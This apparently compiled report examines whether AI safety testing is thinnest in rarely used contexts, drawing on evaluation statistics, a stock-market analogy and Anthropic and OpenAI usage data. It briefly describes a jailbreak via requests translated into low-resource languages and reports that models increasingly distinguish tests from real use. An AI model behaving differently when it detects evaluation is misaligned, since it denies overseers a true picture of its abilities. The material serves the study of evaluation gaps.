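# Are AI safety evaluations thinnest where deployment traffic is lowest?

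## What would it mean for AI testing to be thinnest where use is lowest?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves harmfully or could help someone do harm. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run them before releasing a new model, and government institutes and specialist firms run their own. Most of the systems they test are large language models, programs that answer requests in text or computer code and increasingly carry out tasks by themselves. People use the same model to draft a letter, check a contract, ask about a rash and repair a website, in many languages. Nobody can test every use, so testers have to choose, and they may concentrate on the most common uses and leave rare ones almost unexamined.

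AI testing includes benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, so testers can compare different models' scores on the same material. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail, and they can change tactics as they go. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider that flexibility a key advantage over benchmarks, but they warn that a red team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Developers commonly report their test results at release in a document called a system card.

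A deployment context is a setting in which people use a model, defined by task, language, product and type of user. Traffic is the number of conversations or requests in that context over a stated period. Whoever applies these terms must choose how broadly to define a context, and that choice affects how much traffic it has. All medical questions might form one large context, while questions about the dose of one drug, typed in Yoruba into a pharmacy's app, would form a tiny one. With narrow enough definitions, almost every conversation belongs to the long tail, the many contexts that each have little traffic. Any comparison of testing with use therefore has to divide both into the same contexts.

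### Two claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion is that testing effort falls as traffic falls, and that the resulting gaps contain failures that matter, meaning ones that users will run into or attackers will find.

The effort claim and the failure claim can each be true without the other. A developer might run no tests on wedding speeches in Icelandic, and the model might still be safe there because its training in other languages carries over. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, yet testers give such requests a lot of attention. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Serious failures could still remain in those areas. A researcher needs counts of tests and traffic for the same contexts to support the effort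 claim, and failure rates from both neglected and well-tested contexts to support the failure claim.

A small experiment shows how easy it is to confuse the failure claim with the effort claim. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a "threat-model coverage gap" between the population that testers had in mind and the population that uses a system. Gaikwad put 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and got no unsafe answers in English. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Software translated the requests and labelled the answers, so the exact rate deserves little weight. The result is some evidence for the failure claim, but it has no bearing on the effort claim because Gaikwad didn't count tests or traffic in any of the six languages.

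Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) reported a consensus among developers, outside testers, academics and government institutes that every area of risk had far fewer evaluations than it required, and that the existing ones could only spot-check it. Apollo Research builds and runs such evaluations, and the essay was an appeal for more funding. According to a footnote, the consensus was Apollo's own reading of its conversations, without structured interviews. The essay is still a useful record of what people in the field thought in late 2024, but it did not address whether the shortage was worse where traffic was low.

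*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes how the international network of government AI safety institutes has since changed its name and shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. Evaluation has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

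### Four kinds of rarity

A conversation can be rare because hardly anyone asks for help with its task, such as working with the controls of a particular kind of dam. It can be rare because few of the model's users write in its language, a number only loosely related to how many people speak that language worldwide. It can also be rare because it takes place in a little-used product, or with an old model that a company keeps running for a handful of customers.

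Products are easy to overlook because the underlying model may already be widely tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real past conversations through unreleased OpenAI models to forecast how often the models would misbehave. Their main experiments used ChatGPT conversations and left out the company's Enterprise version, its coding product Codex and the interface other firms use to build on its models. None of those is obscure, but the forecasts apply most directly to the kind of traffic they were based on, so they would also apply less directly to a small product outside the sample.

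Rare outputs, by contrast, can occur in completely ordinary settings. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can go well a thousand times and badly once. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies a model with extra training in secure programming. The model completes one line of code that compares two secret tokens. The safe version uses a function designed to reveal nothing through its running time. The failure is a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failures, and measuring the failure rates before and after the extra training took a few hundred thousand attempts.

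The two problems need different remedies. Neglected languages require prompts in more languages, while the leaking comparison requires repeating the same prompt many times. A benchmark with one question from each of a thousand contexts would be nearly useless for the second problem. The two can also coincide. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. If conversations are independent, the chance that it turns up is roughly one in ten.

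### What the tests are for

Few tests in a rare context may be a fault or may be perfectly sensible, depending on the aim.

Williams and colleagues distinguish stress-testing from estimating how often failures will occur. In a stress test, the tester deliberately picks hard or dangerous situations, including ones that almost never arise in real traffic, so a stress test limited to popular uses would be a bad one. Estimating frequency instead requires test conversations in about the same proportions as real ones. If a service handles a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them come from one context, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten from that context, which is appropriate for estimating frequency. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They write that testers of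 ordinary software typically aim for uniform coverage of possible inputs and outputs, whereas the goal for AI is to cover use as it will be after release.

Tests of dangerous abilities fit neither description. They measure whether a model can, for example, help with a cyberattack. The number of people who ask for such help hardly matters, since one competent attacker may be enough to cause harm.

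Published scores often blur these aims. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail. That share is a frequency over the prompts the benchmark's designers chose, so it carries over to real use only if those prompts resemble real use. Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting benchmark failure rates by how common the relevant situations are in practice.

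### From failures to harm

A simple product links use and danger:

expected harm = traffic × failure rate × severity

The failure rate is the share of conversations in a context in which the model does something it should not, and severity is how much harm one such failure does on average. The first two terms give the expected number of failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows how much that number can reveal. With three answers to each of 90 benchmark prompts, two small models scored almost alike, 0.978 for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 0.989 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. With a hundred answers to each prompt, the rates of harmful output implied 5,361 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for the Google model and 1,262 for OpenAI's. (The prompts came from a safety benchmark, so the figures describe 100,000 requests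 of that sort and not 100,000 ordinary chats.)

Broadwater's calculation assumes that queries are independent. The average doesn't depend on this assumption, but the spread around it does, because correlated failures occur in clusters. The assumption that traffic patterns stay fixed is more of a problem. If attackers discover that a model is unsafe in some neglected context, they will target it, and both traffic and the failure rate in that context will rise.

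Severity is the hardest term to put a number on, because someone has to decide how many wrong recipes are as bad as one leaked password. Multiplying by severity also treats one failure of severity 100 as being as bad as a hundred failures of severity 1, which someone worried about catastrophe may not accept.

### What a clean result proves

Testers very often find no failures in a context, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, the bound is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of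 adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI. If a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 prompts, the bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. That result is informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. A model that fails once in a hundred prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5 percent of the time, but one that fails once in a thousand would pass 59 percent of the time, and one that fails once in ten thousand would pass 95 percent of the time.

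The bound assumes that the test prompts are independent and that they resemble the use in question, and real tests often break both conditions. Benchmark writers tend to produce prompts in families, with many variations on one template, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the others. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, a set of prompts is as informative as an independent set about 29 percent of its size. Kaur also found that prompts from two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Without some reason to think that test and use are alike, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use.

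### Three meanings of "thin"

A hypothetical service handles a million conversations a day in three contexts. Its developer has run 10,000 tests, each independent and typical of its context, and has seen no failures.

| Context | Daily conversations | Severity of a failure | Clean tests | Tests per 1,000 daily conversations | Upper bound on failure rate | Upper bound on daily harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
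| A | 900,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 300 |
| B | 99,000 | 1 | 900 | 9.1 | 1 in 300 | 330 |
| C | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 3 in 100 | 3,000 |

C has the thinnest testing by number of tests. B has the thinnest by tests per conversation, though narrowly, and C has about ten times as many per conversation as A or B. C is thinnest again by remaining risk, meaning the largest expected harm that the tests have not ruled out, with ten times the figure for A. The claim that testing is thinnest where use is lowest is therefore true by number of tests and by remaining risk but false by tests per conversation, so anyone who makes it has to specify the measure.

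The number of tests is the least informative of these measures. Any developer who samples from real traffic will run fewer tests in small contexts, so a low count shows little more than that the context is small. Tests per conversation corrects for size, but a few dozen tests can make a tiny context look well covered even though a failure rate of several percent is still possible. Remaining risk is closest to what people worry about, but it depends heavily on the severity column. If a failure in C were no worse than one in A, the bound for C would be 30, the lowest of the three, and it exceeds the bound for B only when severity is above 11. The 3,000 is also an upper bound rather than a forecast. The true harm in C might be zero, but the developer has too few tests to know.

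The choice of measure can change a release decision. Under a procedure from Li and colleagues, the developer stops testing once the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure falls below a chosen tolerance. Context C supplies one conversation in a thousand, so with a tolerance of 1 percent, the developer could stop without having tested C at all. The guarantee would hold even if every conversation in C failed in a new way, because it covers only how often new failures occur, not how severe they are. How the developer should have divided the 10,000 tests is a separate question, and the answer depends on the aim.

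Outsiders can seldom work out any of the three. Counting tests requires published numbers, and Kaur found only one result in nine documents from leading developers that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Calculating tests per conversation also requires traffic figures for each context, most of which are in the companies' own logs. Estimating remaining risk requires grading severity as well, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, 14 of them with a principled justification.

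## What do thinly traded markets show about attention and error?

Stock markets have much better records of attention and error than AI testing does. Brokerage analysts publish earnings forecasts for companies, so researchers can count how many analysts follow each share and check how quickly its price responds to news. Big companies attract many analysts, while small ones attract few or none. If prices are less accurate where analysts are scarce, that is some reason to expect AI systems to be worse where testers are scarce.

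A price is in error when it differs from what the share is worth given the information available. Nobody can observe that worth directly, so researchers usually infer errors from later returns. A share that was too cheap should do well afterwards. But investors may also demand a high return because a share is risky or hard to sell, and in that case the low price was not an error. Much of the disagreement in this literature is about which explanation fits a given pattern.

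### Paying to be informed

Prices become accurate only if someone does research, which costs money. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that prices therefore can't be perfectly accurate. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back what they spent on research, so everyone would stop doing it. Prices would then reflect no information, and research would become profitable again.

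Their model has one safe asset and one risky asset, and the return on the risky one is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, while nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay try to work out θ from the price. They can't do it exactly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or merely a small supply. Traders keep buying the information until paying for it and relying on the price are equally attractive. At that point

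1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ. The left side is therefore the part of the variation in θ that traders can't recover from the price. The letter a stands for traders' aversion to risk, and n for the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the price leaves about 10.5 percent of the variation hidden. Doubling the cost of information raises that to about 22 percent.

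The amount of random supply does not appear in the formula. More random supply makes the price harder to read, but it also makes private information more valuable, so more traders buy that information, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. The number of informed traders is therefore a poor guide to the price's accuracy. Trading volume is a poor guide too, because trading is light both when information is so expensive that nobody buys it and when it is very cheap or very precise. In the second case, traders believe nearly the same thing and have little reason to trade with one another.

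The usual explanation for why investors neglect small companies is that research has a fixed cost. Studying a small company can take as much work as studying a large one, but an investor can put far less money into it. Suppose the research costs $50,000. A fund that can buy $50 million of a company's stock recovers that cost from a pricing error of 0.1 percent. A fund that can buy only $500,000 needs an error of 10 percent, so it has no reason to look for smaller ones.

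### Shares that few investors know

*A Simple Model of Capital Market Equilibrium with Incomplete Information* (Merton, 1987) starts from the fact that real investors own only a small fraction of the shares they could buy. In the model, investors hold only shares they know about, and everyone who knows about a share agrees on its prospects. Merton's main justification is that following a company has a set-up cost. An investor who hasn't paid it is unlikely to act on the company's announcements, much as a person without a receiver can't pick up a broadcast.

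If only a fraction q of investors know about a company, they have to hold all of its shares between them. Each of them then carries more of that company's particular risk than they would like, and they accept it only at a lower price. The extra return they require is

δ × σ² × x × (1 − q) / q

where δ is risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the return that is specific to the company, and x is the company's fraction of total market value. Merton set δ at 2 and σ² at 0.08. For a company worth $200 million in a $2 trillion market, with 22,500 shareholders out of 45 million investors, q is 0.0005 and the extra return is about 3 percentage points a year.

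Obscure shares earn high returns in Merton's model even though nobody in it makes a mistake, so high returns alone are not evidence that attention prevents error. *Media Coverage and the Cross Section of Stock Returns* reports that shares without press coverage earned more, especially if they also had few analysts, as Merton's theory predicts. But the effect was also strong among shares that are expensive to trade, which suggests errors that traders can't profitably correct. In *The Investor Recognition Hypothesis in a Dynamic General Equilibrium*, Shapiro made Merton's model dynamic and found that a less visible share need not earn a higher premium than a more visible one with lower volatility.

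Merton also counted shareholders at 1,387 companies at the end of 1985. The largest tenth of the companies had almost 600 times the market value of the smallest tenth, but only about 12 times as much value per shareholder. The smallest companies thus had roughly a fiftieth as many shareholders, yet about 12 times as many for each dollar of value. Context C in the hypothetical AI service was in the same position, with the fewest tests and the most tests per conversation. (Funds that hold shares for many people make the real number of investors in large companies higher than Merton's count.)

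### Why traders may leave a wrong price alone

Merton's investors leave a price low because too few of them know the share. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue that professionals may fail to correct a price even when they know it is wrong. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. In their example, two identical contracts for German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and waits for the prices to meet. If the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay another 5,000 marks. A trader who has run out of money has to close the position at a loss, even though the judgement was right.

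Most traders who bet on mispriced assets manage other people's money, and their clients see only the loss. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, if a fully invested fund loses a fraction L of its value, the money it manages shrinks by a fraction a × L, where a measures how strongly clients react. With a = 2, a 10 percent loss shrinks the fund by 20 percent, half from the loss itself and half from withdrawals. The fund therefore has the least to invest when the price is furthest from the true value. Something like this happened in 1990 and 1991, when many investors who had bought falling bank shares had to sell before the recovery.

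Shleifer and Vishny expect professional investors to concentrate on bond and currency markets, where they can judge values with some confidence and profit quickly, and to avoid volatile shares whose true value takes years to become clear. Some of those shares will then stay overpriced and earn poor returns, whereas in Merton's model company-specific risk earns a higher return. Shleifer and Vishny cite fashionable "glamour" shares, which have been volatile and earned disappointing returns, as evidence of pricing errors rather than fair compensation for risk. Their argument does not directly involve thin trading.

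### Fewer analysts, slower prices

Hong, Lim and Stein (2000), in *Bad News Travels Slowly*, tested whether news reaches prices more slowly when fewer analysts follow a company. They looked at momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well or badly to keep doing so. If news spreads gradually, a price will keep moving in the same direction for months, so slower news should produce more momentum.

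*Bad News Travels Slowly* (1998), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the working paper, covers American shares from 1980 to 1996. Buying the top 30 percent of recent performers and betting against the bottom 30 percent earned 0.53 percent a month. When the researchers sorted companies into ten groups by size, the monthly profit peaked at 1.43 percent in the third-smallest group, where the average company was worth $45 million, and was effectively zero in the largest. Bigger companies tend to have more analysts, so the researchers also held size constant. The strategy then earned 1.13 percent a month among shares with unusually few analysts and 0.72 percent among those with unusually many. Coverage mattered more for past losers than for past winners, which makes sense if managers publicise good news themselves and leave outsiders to discover the bad.

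The pattern breaks among the very smallest companies, where the strategy lost money. Hong and his co-authors think the reason is thin trading. When there are few traders, a large order can push a price away from its proper level, and the price then comes back, which is the reverse of momentum. Thin trading can therefore cause errors that don't come from delayed news, and a researcher who measured error by momentum alone would miss them.

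*Market Frictions, Price Delay, and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns* (Hou and Moskowitz, 2005) used a more direct measure, how long a share's price takes to respond to information. The shares with the longest delays earned a large premium that neither size nor liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) could explain. Lack of recognition among investors seemed the most likely cause. Prices also drifted more after earnings announcements for shares with longer delays. The delays are good evidence that some neglected shares have stale prices, but the premium could again be the fair compensation Merton described. The most delayed companies made up only 0.02 percent of the market by value, which would be $10 billion in a market worth $50 trillion.

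### Does attention improve prices, or follow errors?

These comparisons can't establish that an extra analyst would make a price more accurate, because analysts choose what to cover. In *Uncovering Expected Returns*, Lee and So (2016) measured abnormal coverage, the difference between the coverage a company received and the coverage its characteristics predicted. Companies with abnormally high coverage later outperformed those with abnormally low coverage by about 0.8 percentage points a month, the opposite of what a simple theory of neglect predicts. Lee and So also found that abnormal coverage rises after outside shocks make shares too cheap, which suggests that analysts seek out underpriced shares. If so, pricing errors attract attention, and a correlation between coverage and later returns can't show how that attention affected prices.

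A better test needs companies that lost analysts for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Many did in the early 2000s, when some American brokerage firms closed their research departments because funding for research had shrunk. Few brokers charged directly for research, and most paid for it with revenue from trading or investment banking. Trading fell in the bear market of 2000 to 2003, and a 2003 settlement with regulators ended the subsidy from investment banking.

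*Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2012) uses three natural experiments to study how prices change when some investors become better informed than others. The working-paper version (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2009) covers 43 research closures between early 2000 and early 2008, which ended 4,429 cases of an analyst following a company. The affected shares fell by 0.45 to 1.12 percent on the day, depending on the benchmark, and showed no sign of recovery a month later. Small investors sold, while institutions increased their holdings by around 1.4 percent.

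These price falls are good causal evidence that investors value coverage, but they don't prove that prices became less accurate. *The Value of Research* (Kelly and Ljungqvist, 2007) comes closer to proving that. It uses 16,253 losses of coverage from brokers that were cutting back, including 1,792 from brokers that closed. Afterwards, earnings surprises were 16.9 percent larger relative to similar companies that had kept their analysts, and statistical measures of pricing efficiency got worse. The 838 shares that lost all their analysts fell by about 1.1 percent on average, or $8.4 million in market value. Falls were smaller where more analysts remained, which suggests diminishing returns to coverage.

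The closures are the strongest evidence here that attention improves prices. A broker that shuts its whole research department probably isn't acting on news about any single company, whereas one that drops a single industry might know something bad about it. Nearly all the 2007 results held when Kelly and Ljungqvist used closures alone. But an earnings surprise is an error in forecasts, which may differ from the error in the price. Every company in the sample also had an analyst already, so the experiment can't show how a first analyst would affect a company that never had one.

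### Evidence against the simple story

Attention can also cause errors. *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) found that individual investors are net buyers of shares that grab their attention, such as those in the news, those with unusually heavy trading and those whose price has just moved sharply. Barber and Odean argue that this happens because buyers have thousands of shares to search through, while sellers mostly choose among the few they own. Such buying adds traders and volume without adding much research, so the number of people looking at a share matters less than what they are looking for.

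Errors are easier to measure in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Researchers can treat the price as a probability and compare it with the outcome. Tetlock (2008), in *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, studied contracts on sporting and financial events on the TradeSports exchange. Greater liquidity did not make prices more accurate and sometimes made them less so. One possible reason is that traders who supply liquidity by leaving standing offers may be slow to withdraw them when news arrives, which delays the price's adjustment. These were short-lived bets on public events, so the result may not apply to obscure companies, but it is evidence against a general rule that more liquid markets are more accurate.

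Later replications have also weakened the case that small companies' shares are full of pricing errors. In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 anomalies, patterns in returns that standard theory doesn't explain. Once they gave the smallest companies less weight, 65 percent of the patterns failed the usual test of statistical significance. Among those related to trading frictions, the group closest to thin trading, 96 percent failed. A stricter test, which adjusts for the number of patterns researchers have tried, raised the overall failure rate to 82 percent. *Replicating and Digesting Anomalies in the Chinese A-share Market* reports a similar result for China, where about 83 percent of 469 variables produced no significant difference in returns.

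The smallest companies make up about 60 percent of American stocks by number but 3 percent by value, so a study that weights every stock equally is mostly about them. The original patterns may have been flukes found by researchers who had tried hundreds of variables, or they may be real but mostly confined to companies too small to matter to most investors, roughly as a theory of neglect would predict. The replications alone can't show which is true. The choice of weights also affects how safe an AI system looks, because failures in rare contexts count heavily in an average over contexts but for almost nothing in an average over conversations.

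Several papers have found that anomalies earn less in more recent periods, as *Anomaly Time* (2019) notes. Traders may have learned of the errors and corrected them, but anomalies that were flukes would fade too.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Safety testing has a fixed cost, much as investment research does. Someone who wants to test a model in Yoruba needs suitable prompts, people who can judge the answers and some idea of what might go wrong. Most of that costs the same whether the language has a thousand users or ten million, so a developer that values tests by the number of users they protect will leave small contexts until last. But a developer can also choose to spend heavily on testing questions about nerve agents that hardly anyone asks, whereas an investor who studies tiny companies at a loss will eventually run out of money. The theory therefore gives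 a reason to expect thin testing in rare contexts, but developers need not behave that way.

Testing also has diminishing returns. By the rule of three, the first 100 clean tests in a context lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 3 percent, and the next 100 lower it only to 1.5 percent. The difference between small investors and institutions may also apply to AI users. A bank that deploys a model can test it itself, much as institutions can replace a lost analyst with their own research, while a person who uses a chatbot in a small language has to rely on whatever testing the developer did.

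Markets and AI safety evaluations differ in what happens after someone finds an error. A trader who buys an underpriced share pushes its price up. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs keep their strategies secret, but they can't profit without trading, and their trades help to correct the price. An attacker who finds a way past a model's safeguards can use it repeatedly without changing the model. The developer can fix the flaw only after noticing it or receiving a report, and the attacker will try to prevent both. A developer can pay people to report flaws, but it has to set up the scheme and choose the reward, whereas a trader who finds a pricing error can profit directly by trading on it. Low traffic could make attacks easier or harder to detect, because a burst of strange requests stands out in a quiet context only if somebody is watching.

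Outsiders also learn less from other people's research on AI safety than they do in financial markets. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, uninformed traders get part of the informed traders' knowledge for free by looking at the price. No such number exists for an AI model's safety in each context, so users depend on what developers choose to publish. Investors eventually find out how wrong they were when companies report their earnings, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may never connect it with what happened next.

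The size of a small market limits the profit a trader can make there. Suppose a share is 5 percent too cheap and $100,000 of it changes hands each day. A trader who buys a tenth of the volume for 20 days ends up with $200,000 of shares and a gain of about $10,000, or less if the buying moves the price. Low traffic doesn't limit the value of a harmful AI answer in the same way. Working code for a cyberattack is just as useful to a criminal who got it through a rare language or a forgotten product as through the main app. Rare contexts can still be less useful to attackers, for instance if the model writes worse code there. But attackers may find it worthwhile to search at length for a gap in an obscure context, whereas traders may leave an obscure share mispriced because correcting it isn't worth the trouble. The comparison fits accidents better, because the number of people who run into a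 failure by chance depends on traffic.

Shares are also more separate from one another than deployment contexts are. Research that corrects the share price of a Norwegian shipping company does little to correct that of a Korean bank. A developer's contexts often use the same model, so training that removes a failure in one context may also remove it in others that nobody has tested, though Gaikwad found that this protection can be incomplete for translated requests. A failure first found in a rare context may also exist in busy ones, where nobody has yet run the test that would reveal it, so testing a quiet context can be more useful than its traffic suggests.

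## How is the use of AI spread across tasks, places and products?

Judging whether testers neglect low-traffic contexts requires knowing which contexts those are. The most detailed public traffic figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Users' conversations are private, so each company has a program sort them into categories, and its researchers work with the totals.

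### How a program sorts private conversations

Anthropic takes its main categories from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and the specific tasks they involve, such as "modify existing software to correct errors". *AI Impact Review* notes that many researchers who study AI and work use the same catalogue. Anthropic draws a random sample of a million conversations, and Claude matches them to O*NET tasks. Claude also groups requests without a preset list, to catch uses that don't fit the catalogue.

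O*NET lists tasks people do for pay, but 42 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, were personal in February 2026. A parent's question about a child's rash would presumably fall under a task from a medical job, along with questions from nurses, who are better able to notice a bad answer.

In *Economic primitives*, the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) checked several newer classifiers, including one that decides whether a conversation is for work. Researchers compared Claude's labels with a human's on a few conversations that they had permission to read because the users had sent feedback. They judged the labels "directionally accurate" and warned against treating any of the measures as exact. The results also depend on which model assigns the labels. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified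 the same conversations with two versions of Claude. Users mostly delegated the work in 49 percent of conversations according to one version and 45 percent according to the other.

Errors of that size hardly affect the ranking of common tasks, but they can swamp a rare one. Suppose a task has a true share p of all conversations. The classifier recognises a fraction s of the real cases and wrongly adds a fraction f of everything else. Then

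measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If a task's true share of conversations is 0.01 percent, 90 percent of its conversations are labelled correctly, and 0.02 percent of all other conversations are labelled as that task by mistake, its measured share is 0.029 percent, almost three times the true share. About seven in ten of the conversations counted under that task would belong to other tasks.

OpenAI works in a similar way. According to its methods document, its researchers ran classifiers on messages after removing personal details, and did not see the text of the messages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) covers nearly 100 countries and sorts work use into 165 activities, which are much broader than Anthropic's tasks.

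### A few common tasks and thousands of rare ones

Anthropic found more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025. One task, correcting software errors, accounted for 6 percent of conversations. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), updates the figures to February. The table shows the share of use for the ten most common tasks combined.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
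|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Developer interface | 28% | 32% | 33% |

Other firms use the developer interface to build Claude into their own products. The upper row counts each Claude.ai conversation once, however long it is, while the lower row counts single exchanges. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, splits one job into many exchanges. Use of Claude.ai became less concentrated partly because programming moved to the developer interface and partly because new users asked about everyday topics such as sport and home maintenance.

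Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, a very large share if they are counted as one context. But the August 2025 sample from the developer interface contained 298 separate tasks of this kind, and many of those must be rare.

Appel and colleagues give the best figures on the long tail. In August 2025 the least common 80 percent of tasks accounted for 12.7 percent of Claude.ai use and 10.5 percent of use through the developer interface. Among tasks with at least 0.1 percent of Claude.ai use, the distribution was close to a power law:

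number of tasks with at least a share x ≈ 12.5 × x^(−1.13)

with x in percent. By this formula about 13 tasks each had 1 percent of use or more, and about 170 had 0.1 percent or more.

If the 12.7 percent figure still held for the 3,000 tasks seen in November, the 2,400 rarest would have averaged about 0.005 percent of conversations each, or one in 19,000. A tester who drew 10,000 conversations at random from real traffic would have a 59 percent chance of missing a given task that rare.

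Appel and colleagues suggest that some tasks are rare in AI traffic because they are uncommon in life, and give the example of negotiating circus contracts. They suggest others may be rare because the model can't do them well, because it lacks the necessary data or because regulators haven't approved its use. If people avoid a task after seeing the model do it badly, low traffic and poor performance will go together even where testers have spread their effort evenly. A correlation between rarity and failure would therefore be weak evidence that neglect by testers caused the failures.

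The rarest uses don't appear in the data. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any category with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. For groups of requests that Claude forms itself, the minimum is 500 conversations and 250 accounts. On a service with a million conversations a day, a type of request made 499 times a day could fall below the 500-conversation minimum. OpenAI's large 2025 study of ChatGPT reported results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

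Conclusions can depend on how analysts treat tasks that appear only rarely in the data. Anthropic estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the sample. When it counted every task with at least 15, the estimate rose to about 5 points. Anthropic calls the increase mechanical, since the second calculation includes many more tasks.

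### A task can be rare in one product and common in another

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that the 2025 ChatGPT study covered 1.58 million messages from adults with consumer accounts. People asked for information or advice in 49 percent of messages, wanted the model to produce something in 40 percent, and expressed themselves in 11 percent.

OpenAI has since extended its figures on ChatGPT use to September 2026. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests, while writing has fallen from 34 to 21 percent since July 2024 and coding help is down to 4.6 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Looking things up is now about as common as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work requests fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

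Coding is a minor use of consumer ChatGPT and the main use of Claude. The two companies use different categories, and OpenAI's figures leave out Codex, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is large in absolute terms, since it handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, and 4.6 percent of that would be 115 million. Anthropic publishes shares of a sample rather than totals, so an outsider can't add the two companies' traffic together. Anyone who calls a context rare therefore has to specify whether it is rare in one product or everywhere.

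The same model also does different work in different products. In November 2025, teaching and coursework made up 16 percent of use on Claude.ai but only 4 percent through the developer interface. Even how people do the same task can vary by product. Anthropic reports in the June 2026 edition of its index that people who write a blog post in its chat products typically go through 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. Testing the model on blog posts in chat therefore gives limited assurance about such a Claude Code session, where nobody corrects the model along the way.

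OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, so its data give a rare view across providers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied about 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that passed through the service. By late 2025, programming accounted for more than half of all tokens. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, role-play accounted for slightly more than half. These shares can't be taken to represent AI use as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers and enthusiasts, and counting tokens gives extra weight to long sessions. But they suggest that a tester who used ChatGPT's mix of topics as a guide would test role-play in open-weight models too little.

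### Countries and languages

The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025, India for 7.2 percent and Brazil for 3.7 percent. Anthropic divides each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population. On this index, Israel scored 7.0, the United States 3.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By February 2026, the top 20 countries accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent.

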